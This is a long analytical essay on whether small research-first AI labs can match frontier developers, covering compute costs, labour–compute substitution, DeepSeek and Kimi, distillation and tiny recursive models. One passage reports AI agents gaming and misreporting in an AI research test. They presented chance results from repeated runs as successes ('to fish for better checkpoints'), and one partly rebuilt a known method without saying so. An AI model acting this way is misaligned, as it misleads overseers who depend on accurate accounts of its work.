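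This is the most hopeful interpretation for research-first labs, because it means frontier developers may have left a whole class of methods unexplored. It is plausible but has little direct evidence. The speedrun is the closest thing to a test, since its entrants search for improvements at a fixed size. They have made steady progress without finding anything comparable to the Transformer, though they work under tight rules and with a very small model.

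Handing the search to AI hasn't yet changed this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes results from METR, which gave AI agents the speedrun as a task. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further progress. Human contributors made progress more slowly, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but could keep going for longer.

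A method that works best on small compute budgets would be unusually valuable to a small lab, because larger rivals would gain less by copying it. If it gave a tenfold gain at 10^24 FLOP but only a fivefold gain at 3 × 10^25, the gap in effective compute between a small lab and a frontier developer training at those scales would fall from 30-fold to 15-fold even after both had adopted it. But the small lab's advantage would shrink if it used its success to raise money for a large cluster, because its method helps least at that scale.

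## How much compute it takes to discover a better method

A lab may need far less compute to find a method than to take full advantage of it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates that the experiments in the original Transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A frontier developer that trains a Transformer with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, as in the earlier examples, uses 750,000 times as much. If the next important method takes as little compute to find, as Sutskever hopes, a research-first lab can find it on rented chips and seek access to a large cluster later.

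### The hardware behind AlexNet and the Transformer

AlexNet's three creators trained it for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards. They wrote in their 2012 paper that the network's size was limited by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to spend on training, and that they expected faster chips and larger datasets to improve the results. The discovery took little compute, but it gave other researchers a reason to buy more.

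Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, tested the Transformer mainly on translation. One machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips trained the smaller version in 12 hours and the larger one in three and a half days. The smaller version used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training and scored 27.3 for English-to-German translation on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, which combined several models, scored 26.4 and used 23 times as much training compute.

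Repeating the paper's experiments would now cost less than $70. One Nvidia H100 chip running at a third of its peak speed would take about 33 hours, and Epoch AI puts the typical rental price at $2 an hour.

But that covers only the experiments the group reported. A footnote credits one team member with evaluating "countless model variants", most of which probably never reached the paper. In addition, AlexNet and the Transformer are famous because they worked, and other researchers used compute in the same years on ideas that didn't.

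The Transformer experiments weren't especially small for their time, either. The largest rival English-to-French translation system used about 50 times as much compute as the larger Transformer. The same fraction of a 3 × 10^25 FLOP training run is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $1 million in rented compute on the same assumptions. A research-first lab can afford many experiments of that size, but most university groups can't.

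A new method also has to beat a stronger competitor today. The Transformer had to beat LSTMs and convolutional networks, but its successor will have to beat a design that developers have tuned for nine years. In 2017, small models could translate well enough for researchers to compare methods. But many of the abilities that developers now want, such as working on a software project for hours, hardly exist in small models, so researchers can't use small experiments to test whether a method improves them.

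Researchers still make discoveries with little compute. Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's weights during training, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, where a training run takes only minutes. The Chinese developer Moonshot later modified Muon to keep large runs stable and used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Moonshot needed much more compute to learn what had to change at that size than it took to develop the original idea.

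### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, wanted to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting access to compute. Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each improvement, Barnett went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the compute used to train all the models in that paper.

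The table gives Barnett's figures for seven of the 36, with rental costs calculated as for the Transformer.

| Innovation | Year | What it does | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Cost to rent now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | Decides how training adjusts the weights | 1.8 × 10^19 | $30 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Gives the model direct access to all earlier tokens | 4.0 × 10^19 | $70 |
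| FlashAttention | 2022 | Calculates attention with less traffic to the chip's memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | $1,000 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Reduces the memory needed to run a model | 1.9 × 10^21 | $3,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling law | 2022 | Balances model size against data | 1.05 × 10^23 | $175,000 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Compresses the model's working memory | 1.56 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
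| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | $640,000 |

Multi-token prediction took the most compute of the 36, but a lab with $1 billion could pay for the experiments behind it more than 1,500 times over.

Nine of the innovations took almost no computation to discover, mostly because they are faster ways to do the same mathematics, and researchers can check that the answers match without training a whole model. But several of these need many chips for a short time. One method for spreading a training run across a cluster needed hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s. A small lab would struggle to invent such a method, but it wouldn't need one until it trained a large model.

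Barnett estimates that capping total computation at the amount used to train GPT-2 would have blocked only about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US chip export restrictions probably won't slow it much in rival countries.

Newer innovations tend to take more compute, which makes the outlook for a small lab less favorable. Half of the 36 innovations took less than 10^21 FLOP, but all eight from 2024 took more. Barnett finds that compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that used negligible compute. Chips deliver only about 1.3 times as much calculation per dollar each year, so the cost of a typical innovation has nearly doubled annually.

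If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. At current prices, that much computation would cost about $1.7 million, and renting 1,000 H100s for a year would cost $17.5 million. A lab like AMI Labs or Flapping Airplanes could afford either. Frontier training runs have grown about fourfold a year, so experiments have been getting smaller relative to the training runs that use their results.

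Researchers may have used more compute than they needed. In Barnett's data, groups with more hardware ran larger experiments. A group with less might have stopped unpromising tests earlier or chosen different problems. The 2024 innovations came largely from DeepSeek and Meta, which had large clusters. Chinchilla probably did need large experiments, because the mistake it corrected made almost no difference in small models.

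Other gaps in the catalogue make it understate how much compute discovery takes. It leaves out failed experiments, the earlier research behind each paper, and most of the later work to confirm that a method still helps at full size. It also excludes closed models and everything after pre-training. Barnett's figures are good evidence that the experiments behind a single successful idea can take little compute, but they don't measure the compute needed to find out which idea will succeed.

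### Why frontier developers spend so much more

In 2024, when most of these innovations were already public, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute, not counting the final training of released models. That is about 7,000 times the cost of the experiments behind multi-token prediction.

Epoch AI estimated the total from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it put the full research cost at $2 billion and the total at $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years instead, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would fall from about 10% to 8%.

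The cost of the final runs is more uncertain. For GPT-4.5 alone, Epoch AI's plausible range is 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, each costing $1.50 to $3 an hour. Combining the lowest values gives $130 million. Combining the highest gives $1.2 billion, which would still leave more than three quarters of the $5 billion for other uses. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's research compute budget was due to rise to about $9 billion in 2025.

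Not all of the remainder was spent on experiments, but experiments can easily cost billions of dollars if many ideas fail and the developer tests them on large models. Suppose one idea in a hundred works. Testing each idea with 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the compute for the frontier run in the earlier examples, would cost $500,000 per idea, or $50 million per success. Testing each with a tenth of the frontier run's compute would cost $500 million per success.

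A research-first lab with $1 billion could therefore afford about 20 successes at the smaller size but only two at the larger one. Better judgment about which ideas to test would help as much as cheaper tests. If one in ten of the ideas it tested worked, the lab could afford 20 successes even at the larger size.

Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can skip much of this search by learning what worked for the leaders. That implies such companies spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. A lab looking for a new learning principle can't save money this way, because it has nobody to copy.

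### Can better researchers make up for missing compute?

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a formula called a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. The number ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). Compute and researchers are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if below 1.

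Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab hires ten times as many researchers without buying more compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times its old level. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3 times its old level.

| Increase in researchers, same compute | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
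|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can at most double because researchers end up waiting for chips, while at an elasticity of 2 it can grow without limit.

By the same formula, a lab with a tenth of a larger rival's experiment compute needs 2.8 times the rival's research labour to match its output if the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is 0.5, the smaller lab can't exceed a fifth of the rival's output, however many researchers it has.

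Labour in this formula can reflect researchers' ability as well as their number, and most research-first labs are relying on ability. SSI has about 50 employees, so its researchers would have to be far more productive than OpenAI's to provide the same amount of labour. The formula also represents research as a steady flow of output. A lab that needs only one very good idea might do better than the formula predicts, though as much through luck as through efficiency.

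### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at real labs. They wanted to know whether AI that could do AI research would keep accelerating without more chips. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

Their method relies on prices. A lab that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will buy more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. How much more depends on the elasticity:

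ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here σ is the elasticity, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and labs respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they don't change the amount of compute per employee, σ is 0.

The estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes. At that value, and with a equal to 0.5, ten times as many researchers would produce 4.6 times the output.

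But raw compute may be the wrong measure, because informative experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version that counts the frontier-sized experiments a lab could run, calculated as its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

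Both estimates try to explain why labs' spending shifted from wages towards compute, but the explanation depends on how we measure compute. Suppose chips become ten times cheaper per FLOP, frontier models take 1,000 times as much compute, and wages don't change. If we count FLOP, a lab that spends more of its budget on compute seems to be substituting it for people because it is cheaper. But a frontier-sized experiment now costs 100 times as much, so if we count those experiments instead, the same shift in spending makes the lab seem unable to do without them.

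Whitfill and Wu leave open which of the two versions is right. They have better data for raw compute, but adding the size of frontier training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if the raw-compute version were right.

The data have a serious weakness because no lab publishes a yearly record of its research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Whatever the fraction, keeping it constant means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, so the estimate for that version depends mainly on how fast the labs hired. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed a lot. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements.

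The result for raw compute isn't very stable either. When the pair changed how they calculated the price of compute, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. This drop matters less in practice than it sounds, because at 0.89 ten times the researchers would still produce 2.9 times the output. The estimate for frontier experiments stayed near or below zero in every check.

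The data are too weak to establish the true elasticity, but the two versions show that a research-first lab's ability to compete depends on how large its experiments need to be. Cheaper chips and better researchers will help if the lab can learn what it needs from experiments of a fixed size. But if useful experiments have to grow with frontier models, it will fall further behind whenever its rivals build larger ones.

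The number of informative tests a lab can run also depends on how well it can predict large-scale results from small ones. Whitfill and Wu note that a researcher who can extrapolate reliably from a thousandth of the frontier's compute can run 1,000 informative tests with the compute of one full-sized run. In the NYU and Meta experiments, predictions held over about a hundredfold increase in compute. At that ratio, a frontier developer with enough research compute for nine full-sized runs could run 900 informative tests, while a small lab with a thirtieth as much compute could run 30.

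### Do AI researchers change the balance?

If AI systems could do the work of researchers, labour would become much cheaper, but each AI researcher would need compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the number that a lab can run is its inference compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, divided by the compute that each one uses. The lab with the most chips can therefore run the most AI researchers as well as the most experiments. A small lab could rent thousands of AI researchers instead of competing for a few famous people, but it may lose the advantage of its unusually good staff.

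*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats human labour, experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks. A lab that removes its labour shortage may then run short of one of the others. Parallel researchers can also duplicate each other's work. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this by raising research output to a power, λ, which is below 1 when work is duplicated. If λ were 0.5, multiplying research output by 4.3 would make progress only 2.1 times as fast. Copies of one AI model may duplicate work more than people do, because they have all had the same training.

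Current agents can improve a training method when the goal is precise. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial on a speedrun track that counts training steps instead of time. Entrants on this track mainly change the optimiser and its settings. Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 runs, which took 14,000 hours on H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930.

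Prime Intellect, which rents out computing and trains open models, then ran a larger test, described in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It tested 18 models in 153 runs, each with eight H200s, and let some runs continue for more than a week. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the best claimed human result was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap, according to Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Opus 5 closed 54% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

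Fable 5's returns to compute also fell quickly. After one day, or about 190 chip-hours, it had reached 3,010 steps and closed 41% of the gap. It needed nearly eight more days to close another 41%. The best agents mostly combined optimiser techniques that people had already invented, according to Plushcap's summary of *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could match a recent human discovery they had never seen. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. They had to come up with an idea, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

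After similar training times, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over a strong existing method. The figure is 35% on a more generous reading, but GPT-5.6 Sol's method slowed training considerably. Its gains also seem to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved 2%, according to Owen's full report (2026). Owen and Bye describe this as no improvement because it is so close to zero.

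Both models wrote up their work as a success, but they had repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". A lab that relied on such agents would need staff time and compute to check their results.

A shortage of compute probably doesn't explain the failure. If the chips were H100s running at a third of their peak speed, each model had about 90 times as much compute as the reported Transformer experiments used. The comparison is loose, because the agents were improving an existing model rather than training small ones from scratch. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short of the original SDPO, although they had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave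 up after several bad results. Fable 5 fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper.

This is one task based on one discovery, and Owen and Bye say the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. But more recent models have the same weakness. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that on research tasks, models still reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt.

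The developers' assessments are broadly consistent with these results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates all three models in the family below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. For now, then, AI systems that do research mostly help companies that want to refine existing methods and can afford thousands of test runs. They are much less useful to a lab like SSI that is looking for a new learning principle, but they also give its larger rivals little help in finding one first.

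## What low-budget labs and small models have achieved

People who argue that low-budget labs can match richer ones usually cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it scored lower on factual questions in English. US shares fell sharply after R1's release, when many investors learned that training V3 had reportedly cost less than $6 million.

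That figure is probably accurate, but it covers one training run, not everything DeepSeek spent to be able to do that run.

### What DeepSeek's figures cover

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimates the cost of training by multiplying the chip hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does the same for R1.

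| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a trial version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek stated that V3's total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. R1's total also excludes trial runs that DeepSeek did on older A100 chips with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters. Even V3's $10,000 of post-training relied on an early model in the R1 series, because V3 learned some of its reasoning from that model's outputs.

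DeepSeek hasn't published its research budget, but Denain and Wu's study allows a rough estimate. The companies in the study used between 10% and 23% of their research compute for final training runs. If V3's final run took a similar share of DeepSeek's, all of its research compute would have cost about $24–56 million. Buying the cluster would cost about $60 million if each chip, with its share of servers and networking, cost $30,000. These two sums overlap, since DeepSeek could use the same chips for experiments. Neither includes salaries. The peer-reviewed paper on R1, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has more than 100 authors. Paying 100 people $100,000 each for a year would cost $10 million, more than all the training in the table.

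A fair comparison therefore sets V3's final run against another model's final run, not OpenAI's $5 billion research budget. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million GPU hours on faster H100 chips. At $2 per GPU hour, Meta's run would have cost about $62 million, 11 times as much as DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's 11-fold saving is impressive, but the company was catching up, since V3 appeared seven months after GPT-4o. At the catch-up rates MIRI measured, 16- to 60-fold a year, a seven-month delay alone would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5 to 11.

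### How DeepSeek saved compute

Most of the saving probably came from using less of the model at a time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion, or 11 times as many, and the two companies trained on about the same number of tokens. Chip time also differed 11-fold, but the match is partly a coincidence because the companies used different chips and arithmetic.

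Parts of V3 consist of many small networks, called experts, spread across different chips, which makes the model difficult to train efficiently. For each token, the model scores every expert and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If too many tokens go to the same experts, some chips fall behind while others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the training goal, but a large penalty makes the model worse.

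DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable number, b, to each expert's score, s, and picks the experts with the highest values of s + b. After every training step, it lowers b slightly for overloaded experts and raises it slightly for underused ones. Only s determines how much weight each chosen expert's output receives, so DeepSeek can balance the work while barely changing what the model learns.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers take half the memory and chips process them faster, but rounding errors can ruin a training run. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that the technique works on an extremely large model. Because the connections between its chips were slow, it also wrote software that sends data for one part of the calculation while the chips work on another.

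V3 is consistent with the scaling laws. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate the compute needed to train a model with V3's design and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.5 million hours of chip time. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours. Some people have doubted DeepSeek's figures, but the similar estimate is good evidence that the reported hours are realistic. The formulas can't predict how capable the model would be.

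R1 added reasoning for another $294,000. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, with a technique called group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the software scores each one and compares it with the rest:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely. Other methods train a second model to estimate how well an answer is going, and DeepSeek saved compute by not training one.

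R1's own training accounts for only 5% of the total in the table. That training was cheap because DeepSeek started from a strong base model it already had.

### DeepSeek and Kimi in 2026

DeepSeek has kept improving the efficiency of its models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the base version of V4-Flash beats the larger V3.2 base model on most tests. DeepSeek credits this to better architecture, data and training. The methods in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) mainly reduce the working memory needed for long texts. For example, the model's layers share stored information, and the model stores it as 4-bit numbers.

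DeepSeek has also used these savings to train a larger model, V4-Pro, which beats V4-Flash on almost every kind of test. Its Chinese rival Moonshot released a still larger model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. According to the Kimi launch post, K3 relies on two of Moonshot's own inventions, a new form of attention and a new way of passing information between layers.

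Moonshot hasn't said how many chips or tokens it used to train K3. 华尔街见闻 says in *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* that Moonshot's methods made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient, and guesses that the company had resources similar to DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips of the H100's generation but few of Nvidia's newest systems. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, 2.8 times as many as DeepSeek's V3. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as V3, the final run would have cost about $30 million at DeepSeek's cost per calculation. That is cheap for a leading model but several times the figure for V3, and both figures exclude experiments.

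K3 was close to the frontier when it came out. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second only to Claude Fable 5 on a test of office work. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so K3, unlike R1, wasn't sold as a discount alternative. In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with further training. It ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the Chinese companies are probably still some months behind.

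The gap may be wider outside standard benchmarks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (2026), models played the board game Risk against each other with time limits. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was 10 to 13 months older. This is limited evidence because it comes from one game and timed play rewards quick decisions, but Moonshot is unlikely to have trained its model for this task.

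The Chinese companies also compare well with Thinking Machines Lab, a heavily funded American neolab. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K3 scored 157.4 and DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro scored 155.3. Inkling-Small, the better of two Thinking Machines models, scored 150.2.

The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek still need chips despite their efficient methods. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that so many people signed up for K3 that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and had to suspend new subscriptions. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was never money but the US ban on shipments of advanced chips.

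Shan and Patel say in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (2026) that DeepSeek still can't buy the compute it needs, and they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's chips by 2027 or 2028. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model on them (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). This suggests that better methods don't fully substitute for compute, since even the lab best known for efficient methods is working to get more chips.

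### How much of the catching up was distillation?

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI offered another explanation for the Chinese companies' low costs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three others of extracting billions of tokens from American models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure was misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the extracted data.

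AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be useful many times.

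Billions of tokens are enough to teach new skills to a model that already has good general training. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason like R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, that would be 4 billion tokens. Billions of tokens are far too few to replace pre-training, however. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion for V3, and ten billion would be less than 0.1% of that.

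Such data costs little to buy. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, which would barely change the total for V3. Developing the model that produces the answers costs much more, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already paid for that.

The evidence that distillation explains the original R1 is weak. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but several came out after R1. For example, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5's release date as 7 August 2025, almost seven months after R1's. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, so the agencies may be referring to later versions.

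DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper in 2025 that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It acknowledged that the web pages in V3's training data would have included some AI-generated text. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, couldn't rule out copying but said that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggest DeepSeek didn't need it. These attempts are better evidence than DeepSeek's denial because other researchers got strong results from reinforcement learning alone.

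The accusation may be more relevant to later models. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. K3 came just behind Fable 5 on one test, which would fit that claim, but a good model built independently could also have come second.

When US officials raised the issue of distillation in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

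Settling this would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the developers could do. The published record supports the two insiders' view for DeepSeek, whose methods other companies have examined and adopted. For Moonshot and the others, distillation could be anything from a useful extra to the main reason their models are so close to the frontier.

In either case, distillation is a poor strategy for a research-first lab. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and an American startup would find those terms harder to ignore than a Chinese one would. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

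### Tiny models that solve puzzles

In 2025, two small research projects got a lot of attention because their models beat large language models on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one study, the average online worker solved 77% of a set of puzzles from the first version, ARC-AGI-1. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, is harder for AI systems.

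The *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), or HRM, has 27 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 examples, with no pre-training on text. Its designers took the idea of fast and slow processing from the brain. It works as follows:

1. The model turns the puzzle into numbers and sets up two internal states, one low-level and one high-level.
2. A fast network updates the low-level state several times, each time using the puzzle and the current high-level state.
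3. A slow network uses the result to update the high-level state once.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3, then reads its answer from the high-level state.

Training normally traces an error back through every step of a calculation, which takes a lot of memory when there are many steps. HRM's training method traced it only through the last update of each network and treated everything earlier as fixed.

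Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, showed that a simpler design works better. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which came out of a Samsung AI lab in Montreal, uses one network with two layers and 7 million parameters. It keeps the question, x, a draft answer, y, and a set of working notes, z. In each round, the network first updates the notes n times and then updates the answer once:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

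y ← f(y, z)

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual ARC-AGI contest, TRM goes through up to 16 such rounds, which gives it many chances to correct its mistakes. If n is 6, a full attempt takes 16 × 7 = 112 passes through the network. TRM does far more calculation than its parameter count suggests, but still little compared with large language models.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
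|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20–34% | — |
| TRM | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40% | — |
| Grok 4 with an evolutionary search | Not published | 79.6% | 29.4% |

TRM beat DeepSeek's R1, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with less than 0.01% of their parameters. But it didn't beat the best systems that use large models. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) cites the result for Grok 4, a large model from xAI, in the last row. In the Grok 4 system, the model writes many possible rules in plain English, and software keeps and revises the best ones. Another system in the same list scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-1 for an estimated $2.56 a puzzle.

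HRM and TRM also have an advantage in this comparison because they train on the example grids from the test puzzles, though not on the hidden answers. A language model usually first receives those examples when it tries to solve the puzzle. But TRM can do only the kind of puzzle it was trained on, while a language model can also write an email or fix a program.

Later research suggests that HRM's brain-inspired hierarchy wasn't the reason for its success. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites follow-up analyses suggesting that its gains may come largely from recurrence, which means running the same network repeatedly on its own output. TRM's results support this view, since it did better with one network than HRM did with two. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that giving TRM extra internal states for different time scales cut its accuracy from 87.4% to 77.6% in one test.

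TRM also differs from HRM in how it is trained. *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) notes that TRM's training traces errors through more of the steps. TRM also keeps a running average of its weights, which makes it less likely to memorise its few examples. Some of the improvement probably comes from these changes rather than from the simpler design.

So far, the direct successors of these models also mostly solve puzzles. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), for example, tries a different kind of network inside TRM. None has become a general-purpose model that competes with Claude or GPT.

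Researchers are testing the wider idea of recurrence on language, where it doesn't necessarily save compute. *DeepLoop* (2026) trained language models, about the size of GPT-2, that pass each text through the same layers several times. Training the smaller version took 9 hours with one pass and 50 hours with seven. Reusing layers saves parameters, and therefore memory, but each extra pass takes about as much calculation as the first.

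The same project shows how much experimenting a small result can take. The published language experiments used about 3,700 hours of chip time, and experiments that the researchers left out used about 7,000 more.

### Saving data by spending compute

Some researchers reverse the usual problem by fixing a small amount of training text and asking how good a model can become with unlimited compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), from a group at Stanford, did this with about 200 million tokens. The NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest, uses 100 million. Its name plays on the NanoGPT speedrun, which rewards fast training.

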